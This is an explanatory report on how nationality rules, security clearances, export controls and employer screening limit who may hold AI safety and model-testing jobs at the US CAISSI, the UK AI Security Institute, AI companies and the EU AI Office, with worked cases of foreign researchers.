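# Citizenship, security clearance and export-control limits on who can hold AI safety jobs

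## Four kinds of limit on who can be hired

An AI safety role is a job testing, securing, aligning or overseeing advanced AI systems, in a government, a company or a nonprofit. Governments and employers close some of these jobs to people because of their citizenship, where they have lived or the technology they would see at work. People often confuse four separate limits: a nationality rule for the post, a security clearance, an export licence for what the employee will see, and the employer's own screening. Each depends on different facts about a person, so an applicant can pass one and fail another. A visa or other permission to work is a separate requirement and doesn't satisfy any of the four.

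### Who imposes each limit, and on what grounds

A nationality rule is the simplest. A government sets it for its own posts, and it depends on citizenship, or sometimes on settled immigration status, whatever the applicant's record. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, employs only US citizens. Most career posts in the US government belong to the "competitive service", and according to OPM's *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply*, a guidance page from the federal personnel office, only citizens and US nationals may hold those. (US nationals who are not citizens are a small group, mostly from American Samoa.)

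US agencies can in rare cases hire a non-citizen when no qualified citizen is available. For posts outside the competitive service, the Department of Commerce (2023) allows non-citizens if immigration law, the appropriations act and any statute specific to the unit all permit it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, is much more open. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists technical jobs as open to almost all nationalities and applies the civil service nationality rules to the other jobs.

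A security clearance is a government decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Vetting means any background check, whether or not it leads to a clearance. The basic US rules come from *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which ordinarily limits eligibility to US citizens. Citizens must still be investigated, and their record has to show loyalty, reliability and freedom from conflicting allegiances, among other things. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. People usually can't get a clearance in advance to improve their job prospects, because in most agencies somebody has to show that the job needs it. British vetting depends more on how long a person has lived in the UK.

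The 1995 order also lets an agency with compelling reasons give a non-citizen employee with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular project. Investigators must be able to cover the last ten years of the person's life, and the access cannot go beyond what the US government would release to the person's own country. Only the head of the agency, or a designated senior official, can make exceptions to those conditions. A specialist from a close ally might well be granted access, but a Chinese citizen would presumably be allowed to see very little, because the United States releases so little classified material to China.

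An export licence covers the information an employee may receive and does not directly restrict who can be hired. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on civilian technology with military uses, showing controlled technology to certain foreigners inside the United States counts as exporting it to their country (a "deemed export"). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these rules, states that they do not regulate hiring. Its *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe an Indian citizen who once spent three years at an organisation on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. An American company may employ this person if their work papers are in order, and it needs an export licence only if it intends to release listed technology to them that would need a licence for India.

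So the export limit depends first on immigration status and then on the country of the person's latest citizenship or permanent residence. The government can lift this limit more easily than the others, because BIS can grant a licence for one named employee. BIS can also impose it abruptly. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its newest models. Two weeks later, a further letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for the more specialised of the two, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls.

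Employers also do their own screening. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic says it vets personnel strictly and monitors for risks from insiders. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns of people who apply for jobs under false identities. On a smaller scale, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for developers and governments, says it checks backgrounds and references at hiring, then gives new staff confidentiality training that includes mock questioning (METR, 2026).

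Screening of this kind looks at identity, past conduct and sometimes foreign contacts. The employer can relax it freely but has less freedom to tighten it, because discrimination law restricts the use of nationality and state privacy law restricts background investigations. In California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and get written permission, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains.

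### Foreign persons and US persons

Export law's terms for people do not match everyday usage. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a foreign person as any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green card holder) or a protected individual, a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. In the EAR, "foreign national" means the same thing. A US person is anyone in one of those three groups, and Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for staff who handle controlled research, uses the term the same way. Students, tourists and employees on work visas are foreign persons, however long they have lived in the country.

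The common term "non-citizen" is therefore too broad for the people whom the export rules restrict. Fortune (2026) reported that the June order applied to Anthropic's "own non-citizen employees". Read literally, that includes staff with green cards, who are not foreign persons.

The definition that matters for hiring is the working one, in which a US person is anyone who is not a foreign person. The EAR's formal definition of "U.S. person" applies only to a list of particular sections, and for those sections it also covers anyone who is in the United States. A visa holder in Boston can therefore be a US person under one of those sections and a foreign person under the deemed export rules.

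### The definitions applied to four people

The table shows how the formal rules apply to four people with the same skills. It leaves out employers' own screening, which varies by company.

| Person | Status in export law | Job at CAISSI | US security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in the US on a work visa | Foreign person | Closed | Limited access only, by exception |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | US person | Closed | Limited access only, by exception |
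| Chinese-born US citizen | US person | Open | Eligible, subject to investigation |
| British citizen in London | Foreign person | Closed | Limited access only, by exception |

A Chinese citizen on a work visa can take a job at an American AI company, but releasing controlled technology to that person counts as an export to China. The EAR has standing exceptions that let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but according to Just Security, there are no comparable exceptions for Chinese nationals. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, are stricter and carry a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

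A later move can change the result under one set of rules but not the other. Suppose the same engineer had become a permanent resident of the UK before coming to America and kept that status. By the reasoning the Bureau of Industry and Security applies to an Indian citizen in that position, a release would count as an export to the UK. China would still count under ITAR, because every citizenship a foreign person has ever held counts under those rules, as Boston College explains.

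A green card removes the export-control limit but has almost no effect on the others. Its holder can read controlled source code without a licence, as a citizen can, but still cannot get an ordinary security clearance or be hired by CAISSI, the government center that tests private AI companies' models. A green card holder could therefore have one of the most sensitive jobs at one of those companies and be ineligible for a junior post at CAISSI.

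The Chinese-born US citizen faces no formal bar of any kind. The 1995 order prohibits discrimination by national origin in clearance decisions, and former Chinese citizenship has no effect under the export rules once a person has naturalised. Investigators may still consider anything relevant to security, including the potential for coercion. Under the government's guidelines, officials weigh foreign influence and foreign preference, so an applicant's close relatives in China may count against them even though their birthplace cannot. How much those relatives matter will depend on the official and the details of the case.

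US export law applies to technology sent abroad, so it can affect the British citizen even if they have never been to the United States. Sending controlled technology to this person in London is an ordinary export to the UK, which an exception may well cover. The June order did not distinguish between allies and rivals in this way. DW, citing the New York Times, reported that the order could stop Anthropic's employees in Britain and Canada from using the models. British citizenship meets the nationality rule for a job at AISI, but long periods abroad could cause problems in vetting. AISI advises that even its lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence.

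### Why safety roles run into these limits

Just Security judges that most people at an AI company will never need to see or generate controlled information. Testers are different because they have to examine models before release, often in a more dangerous form than the public will ever get. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gives outside testers early versions of unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some organisations, the model's written reasoning. Biology experts have worked with a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. Testing only the finished product would not show what the model could do if somebody got around its safeguards.

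Some security staff also have access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy without the company's help. Just Security recommends the most rigorous vetting for the few employees who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards.

Testing a model can itself produce sensitive material. A tester finds out whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a power grid by asking it, and a capable model may give a good answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, in any form, including a formula, a diagram or a conversation. Just Security argues that a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could therefore release controlled information to whoever runs it, even when the model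 itself is not under export control. This is a lawyer's reading of the regulations, and it would not make every alarming answer a controlled one. But the company cannot always know beforehand which answers will be controlled, which is a reason to keep some foreign staff away from the test altogether.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic found the risk hard for a private company to assess alone and turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The agency began testing a Claude model in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the work was sensitive. Anthropic and the NNSA later built a filter to detect worrying nuclear questions, but according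 to Anthropic, the agency had to keep some information classified. Anthropic therefore had to check the filter without seeing everything the government knew, using hundreds of artificial test cases it generated from the agency's example prompts.

Plenty of safety research involves none of this. A researcher can study why a public model deceives its users, or build a better test for deception, and publish everything. BIS excludes published information from its export rules, except for some encryption software. It also excludes "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A Chinese citizen on a visa can therefore do this work in the United States without an export licence. Testing an unreleased model under contract fits that definition less easily. OpenAI, for example,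 has its testers sign non-disclosure agreements, treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential and reviews what testers want to publish.

A small organisation can do both kinds of work. METR (2026), in an account of two attacks on its systems, sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive: published results; unpublished work on public models; outputs of private models and access to models that lack their usual safeguards; and company secrets such as training methods and release dates. METR tries to keep barriers around the upper two categories without slowing down everybody else. It also counts models under government access restrictions as sensitive, so an order like the one in June can immediately move a model up a category.

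The attacks modestly tested that arrangement. In March 2026 intruders stole a key from a METR researcher who had no sensitive access and used about $600,000 worth of credits, all on public models. In May METR discovered that some private-model data had accidentally ended up in a database meant for public-model results, where a software bug left it exposed. METR found no sign that the attackers had reached the data.

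## The US government's AI testing center: citizens only

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). Its home page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA explainer (Friesen, 2024, since revised), cites the order as Executive Order 14434 of 29 September.

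The center, CAISSI, tests commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with the companies. It also assesses foreign models, including several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. It has six teams, and offices in Washington and San Francisco. Its careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, states that employment requires US citizenship. The page lists no exception for green card holders or for particular teams, and gives no reason for the requirement.

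### The law behind the rule

Most of this is ordinary civil service law. USAJOBS, the government's job site, has described three limits on hiring non-citizens. Executive Order 11935 reserves the competitive service for citizens and US nationals. In its annual spending acts, Congress bans agencies from paying people from many foreign countries. Immigration law requires them to have permission to work. According to OPM's *Federal Employment of Non-Citizens*, the executive order does not apply to posts outside the competitive service, but the other two limits do. CAISI's wording is slightly stricter than the executive order because it leaves out US nationals.

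Congress has changed the exemptions to the pay ban over the years, and recent versions have generally let agencies pay green card holders who are seeking citizenship. The ban would therefore stop CAISI from paying most researchers on work visas, but probably not these green card holders. The obstacle for them is the competitive service rule.

That rule has two main exceptions. OPM can approve a non-citizen for a competitive post in a specific case, or for a temporary appointment, when this would "promote the efficiency of the service", in the words of the Department of Commerce's hiring rules. Such appointments are very rare. More often, an agency that has found no qualified citizen uses a special authority to take the post out of the competitive service and fill it with a non-citizen. Someone hired this way does not gain normal civil service status, and can't move or be promoted to a competitive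 post unless the agency again finds no qualified citizen.

Neither exception applies just because an occupation is short of candidates. NIST has advertised CAISSI jobs under "direct-hire authority", which the government grants for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. This lets NIST skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans, but the citizenship requirement still applies. To hire a foreigner, an agency needs a stronger finding than a severe shortage. If 20 posts are open and three qualified citizens apply, the shortage is severe, but the agency must still consider those citizens first.

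The government could loosen the rule without a new statute. Federal regulations (eCFR) say OPM may take positions out of the competitive service when filling them through competitive examination is not practicable. OPM would decide whether AI testing jobs qualify, and the center would still have to be willing to hire non-citizens.

### What the job notices ask for

NIST advertised the five posts below while the center was still called CAISI. Two of them also require a high-level security clearance.

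| Post | Main work | Clearance in the stated qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Compare models' hacking abilities with the methods of real attackers; brief national security officials | Current Top Secret with SCI |
| Chemical and biological security | Design tests of language models for chemical and biological risks; coordinate them with other agencies | Current Top Secret with SCI |
| Biological AI models | Test specialised biology models, such as tools for designing molecules | None stated |
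| Agent Security | Attack AI agents to find their weaknesses; write security guidelines | None stated |
| Frontier Assessment | Measure US and foreign models; track international competition | None stated |

The United States has three levels of security clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. They correspond to the harm that a leak could do, and Top Secret covers information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave" damage to national security. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is mostly intelligence that would reveal sources or methods. Agencies keep it in separate compartments rather than treating it as a fourth level, and a person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to access any of them.

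To get a clearance, an applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, money and drug use. For Top Secret, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. An official then weighs the results. In recent years a first Top Secret clearance has usually taken many months. Foreign relatives or long periods abroad can lengthen the wait because investigators have more to check.

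For the cyber post, NIST avoids this wait by accepting only people who already hold the clearance, because the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". It uses the same words for the chemical and biological security post. A citizen with an excellent record in AI research who has never held a clearance therefore cannot get either job, and usually cannot obtain a clearance first and apply later. In practice the two posts are open mainly to people who have worked for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, their contractors or a national laboratory, a far smaller group than US citizens with the right skills.

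This seems slightly inconsistent with NIST's description of the center as leading "unclassified evaluations". The duties in the cyber notice may explain why. The person hired has to check that the center's test scenarios resemble what hostile states do, and much of what the government knows about that is classified, though the test itself can still be unclassified.

The other three notices do not mention a clearance in their duties or qualifications, and none of the five mentions the Secret level. The three posts could still require a clearance, because an agency can set a post's clearance level separately from its qualifications. NIST wants the Agent Security staff to try to hijack AI agents and to advise other agencies on using them safely. The Frontier Assessment notice lists joint work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, so that post may well come close to classified matters.

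NIST's clearance requirements can differ between jobs on the same subject. For the biological models job, which involves running "national security-related evaluations", choosing test data and measuring the uncertainty in the results, NIST doesn't mention a clearance. The other biology job requires Top Secret with SCI. The main difference seems to be that the second employee represents the center in working groups with other agencies.

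Even staff without a security clearance must be found suitable for federal employment, take drug tests and disclose their finances confidentially.

### Ways to work with the center without joining it

The citizenship rule covers employment, and the center works with outsiders in other ways. In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to get in touch about federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. It stated no citizenship condition for any of these, although the jobs plainly have one.

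Guest researchers, whom NIST calls associates, work in its buildings without being its employees. NIST's researchers work with about 1,700 American and 800 foreign associates in an average year, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Foreign associates must disclose their employment, affiliations and sources of funding. A foreign researcher could therefore in principle be a guest at CAISI. The center would have to decide which unreleased models the guest could see, and the export rules might require a licence for some material.

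CAISI's Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in everyday use, also takes part in the National Academies' research associateships, a fellowship programme that takes applications in February and August. This probably doesn't help foreigners, because NIST has traditionally limited its postdoctoral places in the programme to US citizens.

Agreements with other organisations look more promising. NIST reports that the center signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, an American nonprofit. The staff of such a partner stay on its payroll, so neither the competitive service rule nor the federal pay ban applies to them. Their role depends on what the center agrees to share. The center has also run joint tests with AISI, which hires most nationalities for technical jobs. A researcher from India or France could therefore work from London on a test with CAISI's staff while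 being ineligible for a job at CAISI.

### NIST's limits on foreign guests in 2025 and 2026

The guest researcher route became much less certain within weeks of the December invitation. NIST had already tightened its security reviews. In November 2025, *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025) revised NIST's 2023 guidance on foreign collaboration and added a table for rating the risk of each case. Its stated aim is to reduce an organisation's security risks while still letting it benefit from "the best foreign talent available". Under the table, ties to universities or military bodies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela or Syria count as signs of high risk.

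In February 2026, Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported that NIST was limiting foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years, with a two-year agreement and a possible one-year extension. The news site relied mostly on anonymous sources inside NIST, who said that Craig Burkhardt, the acting director, would have to approve every agreement personally and that laboratory heads would have to show that no qualified American was available. A science doctorate usually takes five years or more, so a foreign student could not expect to finish one at NIST.

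NIST planned to review existing agreements in order of country risk. It set a deadline of 31 March for people from countries it considered high risk, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Medium-risk countries would follow by 30 September and close allies by the end of the year. The three-year limit was the same for all countries, which seems inconsistent with guidance to judge risk case by case. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), scientists at NIST also understood the limit to cover green card holders and to count time already served.

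The number of people at risk is uncertain. A government official told Boulder Reporting Lab that about 500 of the nearly 6,000 people at NIST were international guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs. GAO's figure of 800 foreign associates is higher, perhaps because it counts everyone who comes during a year. Physics Today found 33 international students from NIST's two main partner universities doing their research at NIST. At one of those universities, the University of Maryland, it found another 20 postdocs and 11 senior scientists who would be affected. None of these counts separates AI researchers from physicists, and most of the people quoted worked on quantum science and measurement.

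NIST played the policy down once it became public. In a 17 February statement published by Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), it said that the new criteria were still under development and that it intended its foreign associate programme for short-term collaborations. Sources inside NIST, however, said that managers were already changing agreements and telling some researchers to find new laboratories. Physics Today's interviews support their account, since several researchers had learned that their permission to work would end on 31 March.

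Staff received nothing in writing on the subject until 6 March, when Burkhardt emailed them that NIST had no explicit ban on associates from any country and no fixed time limit (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026). Managers stopped shortening agreements but had not restored the ones they had already shortened. Burkhardt also wrote that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, so the limit could return in some form. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway, and a quantum company that depended on NIST's facilities announced it would leave Colorado.

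### The reasons for the rule and the shortage of candidates

The case for restricting guests is mainly about theft and foreign influence. GAO reports that countries of concern have tried to get information through joint research, and NIST said in February that it wanted to minimise "risk to the nation". At a congressional hearing shortly before the cap became public, Rich McCormick, a Republican from Georgia, argued that the United States trains foreign scientists who then go home and compete with it. Researchers in Boulder answered that many of these scientists stay for the long term.

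CAISI has a stronger reason than the rest of NIST to prefer citizens. Its tasks include looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models, working with the intelligence agencies and defending American companies against foreign regulation. A Chinese citizen who assessed Chinese models for the US government would be in a difficult position, particularly if they had family in China, and a government can reasonably want citizens to represent it abroad. These arguments apply well to the cyber and frontier assessment work, but they are much weaker for a Canadian with a green card who measures whether office workers get more done with a chatbot, the kind of study the Applied Systems team runs. Citizenship is also an imperfect sign of loyalty. GAO warns that American researchers can be a threat too, and gives the example of a former Harvard chemistry professor.

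The harm done by the citizenship rule is harder to measure. In four of the five notices NIST claims a "severe shortage of candidates", but it needs that finding to use direct hire, and the finding applies to whole occupations. It is therefore weak evidence of how many CAISSI posts stayed empty, or of whether foreigners would have filled them. By 30 September 2026 none of the six teams was hiring, so the rule was not then excluding anyone from an advertised vacancy.

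Evidence from elsewhere in NIST suggests that limits on foreign talent do harm, though in a different field. James Kushmerick, who runs its Physical Measurement Laboratory, told Congress early in 2026 that quantum science had too few qualified people, American or foreign, to fill all its jobs. Weeks later he explained the three-year limit to his staff. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) warned Burkhardt that the limit would also make it harder for companies to work with NIST, especially in new fields where American industry relies heavily on foreign talent.

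The White House has since spoken more favorably of foreign scientists. In its August 2026 science and technology strategy, it promises to attract and keep top global talent in fields critical to national security, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026). The administration had said in its 2025 National Security Strategy that global talent "undercuts American workers". CAISI kept its citizenship requirement when it updated its careers page six weeks after the new strategy came out.

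## The UK AI Security Institute: most nationalities, with vetting by residence

The AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's counterpart to the US testing center, has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job notice, *Director AISI*. It can sponsor visas for its technical jobs, which are open to "almost all nationalities", but its other jobs follow the civil service nationality rules. Foreigners who meet those rules may still be ineligible for some posts, because security vetting usually requires several years of residence in the UK.

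### Who the civil service nationality rules leave out

According to the Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, the official text of the civil service's nationality rules, statutes from 1700 and 1919 bar "aliens" from civil service jobs, meaning anyone who is not a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a British protected person, a rare status left over from the empire. Parliament has since made exceptions, chiefly for Europeans with status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which protects people who lived in the UK before the end of 2020. Some Turkish workers also qualify.

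These categories reflect Britain's history more than its current alliances. Citizens of India, Nigeria or Singapore who have permission to work can take an ordinary civil service job, but most Americans and Japanese cannot, and neither can most French or German citizens who moved to London after 2020. Stateless people are ineligible even if they have past connections with the UK. A Chinese citizen counts as an alien, but someone from Hong Kong with British National (Overseas) status does not, because the British Nationality Act 1981 treats people with that status as Commonwealth citizens.

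Permanent residence may not be enough to qualify for a non-technical job at AISI. Its careers page lists indefinite leave to remain, roughly the British equivalent of a green card, as one way to qualify, but the fuller list in its job notices accepts such leave only from people who were eligible for the EU Settlement Scheme by the end of 2020. A Chinese or American citizen with indefinite leave therefore seems to be ineligible.

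Ministers can also reserve a post for UK nationals if they think it needs special allegiance to the Crown and it involves intelligence, other information that could damage national security, or immigration control. The law itself reserves every post in the intelligence agencies. About a quarter of civil service posts are reserved, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* guidance.

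Some of AISI's work could presumably meet that test, but the government has not reserved even the director's job, which includes leading AISI's dealings with the national security community. The June notice for the post invited applications from Irish and Commonwealth citizens. Canadians are therefore eligible to run AISI, although they cannot take junior jobs at CAISSI.

### The legal route for everyone else

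To employ an American or Chinese citizen in London, AISI needs an exception to the ban, and the only one that seems to fit is an "aliens' certificate". Section 1 of the Aliens' Employment Act 1955 lets a minister issue a certificate for a named person if no suitably qualified British candidate is available, or if the foreigner has "exceptional qualifications or experience" for the work. A minister can also issue one for a whole class of jobs if there are not enough qualified British candidates.

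A department that relies on exceptional qualifications does not have to show that it looked for a British candidate and failed to find one, whereas American agencies usually have to show that no qualified citizen is available. The difference could matter a lot in AI safety, where a few researchers have skills that hardly anybody else has.

A certificate lasts five years, and the minister can issue another if the grounds still apply. The employee's appointment is conditional, but the department can make it permanent if they become British. The Cabinet Office must give Parliament a yearly list of the certificates in force and the number of people employed under them.

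AISI has not said publicly that it uses certificates. But the other exceptions in the 1955 Act cover only posts overseas and the European and Turkish groups, so certificates seem to be the only exception that could apply. The system is still running, as the Cabinet Office explains in its *Civil Service Nationality Rules privacy notice* that it may use people's data to issue certificates. A certificate for a whole class of technical jobs would explain how AISI can make such a general offer to foreign applicants, but that is a guess.

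AISI also does not explain which nationalities "almost all" leaves out. The civil service rules contain no list of banned countries. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* (2025), guidance from the government's main vetting body, refers to countries with which the UK has "more challenging relationships" but does not name them. In some of its own notices, AISI states that it may be able to offer jobs to applicants of any nationality. The "almost" could refer to a few particular countries, or AISI could just be avoiding a promise it can't always keep. No published rule excludes Chinese applicants, but they have no firm assurance that they are eligible.

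AISI has a separate exemption that speeds up hiring but doesn't change the nationality rules. Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, but AISI wanted researchers who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot of "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of specialists without a full competition. AISI must still put them through several technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it uses the approvals.

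Some senior technical jobs are less open than the careers page suggests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) notices *Workstream Lead*, for a post running a research team, and *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems* both used the standard civil service nationality list and ruled out visa sponsorship. Most Americans could therefore apply to join AISI's cyber team but not to lead it. The wording is standard civil service text, so AISI may be more flexible in practice, but a foreign applicant would reasonably conclude from either notice that the job was closed to them.

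### The four levels of checks

The British government sorts information into three classes. OFFICIAL covers most government business, SECRET covers information whose release could threaten lives or damage the country's security, and TOP SECRET covers information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage. The department responsible for a post chooses the level of checking, mainly according to which class of information the post involves.

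The table follows the government's *National security vetting* guidance, with residence periods from AISI's careers page.

| Level | Main checks | Access | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL; SECRET only exceptionally, under supervision | No set minimum |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS, a security questionnaire, all convictions, MI5 records | People, places and information of interest to terrorists | Two years or more |
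| Security Check (SC) | The CTC checks, plus credit and financial history | Regular SECRET; occasional supervised TOP SECRET | Two years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | The SC checks, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | Regular TOP SECRET | Ten years or more |

BPSS is a check by the employer, not a formal clearance, and is the easiest level for someone who has just arrived in the UK. According to the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), applicants who spent a total of six months or more abroad in the previous three years must account for that time, and employers may ask for a police certificate from another country.

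CTC is less demanding than it sounds. It mainly adds the questionnaire and the search of MI5's records to BPSS, and officials interview the applicant only if something is unresolved. Regular access to SECRET information requires SC, which also includes a check for money problems that could make someone vulnerable to bribery.

DV is far more intrusive. The interview usually takes about three hours and covers family, money, drug use, foreign travel and general political views, according to UK Security Vetting's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says in its explainer *Government security vetting* that the process can take more than six months.

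Official documents give different figures for how long an applicant for SC should have lived in the UK. AISI gives two years or more. *National Security Vetting Manager* (2025), a job notice from DSIT, the science department that AISI belonged to at the time, gives five, although the person hired was to work mainly with AISI. The Cabinet Office's 2018 controls give three to ten years across the clearance levels.

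None of these periods is an absolute requirement. Officials want enough years of British records to search, but under the 2018 controls a lack of residence is "not necessarily a bar". DSIT encouraged people with long spells abroad to apply but warned that it could not take some of their applications forward.

Residence can also count against British citizens. A British researcher who comes home after ten years in California may have more difficulty with the residence part of DV than an Indian citizen who has spent those years in Manchester. The US system would normally exclude the Indian citizen from an ordinary clearance on citizenship alone.

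Britain also differs from the United States in when applicants need a clearance. Under Cabinet Office policy, employers should not expect them to hold one already, unless the post is short-term and urgent. AISI can therefore choose a researcher first and sponsor their vetting afterwards. NIST's two Top Secret notices were open only to people who already held that clearance.

### What AISI's job notices ask for

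AISI requires surprisingly little vetting for much of its technical work. Its cyber and autonomous systems team uses AI models to break into simulated networks and tests unreleased models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The team's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to people who don't see a suitable vacancy, requires BPSS and states a "strong preference" for people eligible for CTC. AISI used the same wording when it invited specialists in controlling and investigating AI agents, and both times it added that some jobs might need a higher level of vetting.

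The preference for CTC gives longer-term UK residents a mild advantage, regardless of nationality. A researcher who has just moved to London can apply, but will usually lack the two years of residence that CTC requires.

AISI asked for much more in its *Research Scientist* notice for the Strategic Awareness team, which studies where AI is heading and briefs senior officials. Applicants needed SC clearance, with at least two years of UK residence, and had to be willing to undergo DV. The duties included literature reviews, forecasting and data analysis, which sound less dangerous than testing whether a model can break into a company's network.

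The difference makes sense if clearance depends on access to government secrets. Somebody who writes about AI for senior officials may need to read intelligence, while an unreleased commercial model is not classified just because it is dangerous or valuable. A department can also require SC or DV for people who don't handle classified papers but could do as much damage as those who do. AISI could presumably apply that rule to testers of unreleased models, but it has not done so across its technical jobs. This approach gives it a wide choice of testers, but makes it rely more on technical controls and supervision to protect what the companies share.

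Elsewhere in Britain, AI security work closer to the intelligence agencies is much more restricted. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a job studying new AI-enabled methods of cyberattack. The institute required eligibility for DV and asked applicants for their nationality at birth and town of birth. It warned that past nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth could all restrict eligibility because of conditions its security partners set. Applicants for its more sensitive jobs typically need five to ten years of residence, but years in another NATO country can count. For a different job, on protecting old industrial control systems, the institute required only SC eligibility.

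### A Chinese citizen who arrives in London today

Suppose a Chinese machine learning researcher who has never lived in the UK moves to London in December 2026. They could apply for AISI's technical jobs that need only BPSS. AISI could sponsor their visa but would probably need a certificate to employ them, and being ineligible for CTC would count against them. They could not take a non-technical job, or a senior technical post advertised under the standard nationality list. In practice, they could not get a post that requires SC either.

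The visa may involve a further check. Foreigners who do research at doctoral level or above in certain subjects need government approval before they apply for a visa, according to Imperial College London's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* page. AISI's careers page does not mention the scheme, so an applicant would have to ask whether it covers the job.

By December 2028 the researcher will have two years of residence. On AISI's figures, they could then be considered for CTC and SC, and so for a job like the one in Strategic Awareness, whose notice stated no nationality requirement. If officials apply DSIT's five-year period instead, the researcher could not be considered for SC until December 2031. Non-technical jobs will still be closed to them.

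By December 2036 they will have the ten years of UK residence that Developed Vetting (DV) usually requires. But many posts at that level involve intelligence, and ministers may have reserved them for UK nationals. A Chinese citizen cannot hold a reserved post, however long they have lived in Britain.

Becoming British would open the non-technical jobs and remove the basic nationality bar to reserved posts. The researcher would normally lose their Chinese citizenship, because China does not recognise dual nationality. Cabinet Office rules also let a department set extra conditions for a reserved post, including the nationality of one or both parents, so somebody born in China to Chinese parents could be ineligible even after decades as a British citizen.

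Meeting the residence period only lets officials start the checks. There is no fixed list of grounds for passing or failing. UK Security Vetting or the department weighs everything it has learned, including ties to countries with which Britain has difficult relations, against the needs of the post. For this researcher, the questions would probably concern parents in Beijing, former colleagues at Chinese universities and whether anybody could put pressure on them. Officials are supposed to set aside cultural bias and consider personal circumstances only if they create a real vulnerability. How officials apply that to an applicant with close family in China is hard to predict, and no published figures show how often such applicants pass.

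Job applicants who are refused clearance may never learn the reason, and they cannot use the vetting appeals system. They can complain of discrimination to an employment tribunal or ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. Existing staff can appeal within their department and then to an independent panel. The researcher would therefore have a right to appeal if they joined AISI in a job that needs only BPSS and applied for SC later.

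They could also work on AISI's research without joining the institute. Its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams worldwide, whose members are not civil servants.

### Other governments' institutes

The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission, whose rules require temporary and contract staff to be citizens of an EU country unless the Commission authorises an exception. A British or Chinese researcher would need that exception even with permanent residence in Belgium. Staff who handle EU information classified as confidential or above also need a security clearance, which relies on vetting by a national authority.

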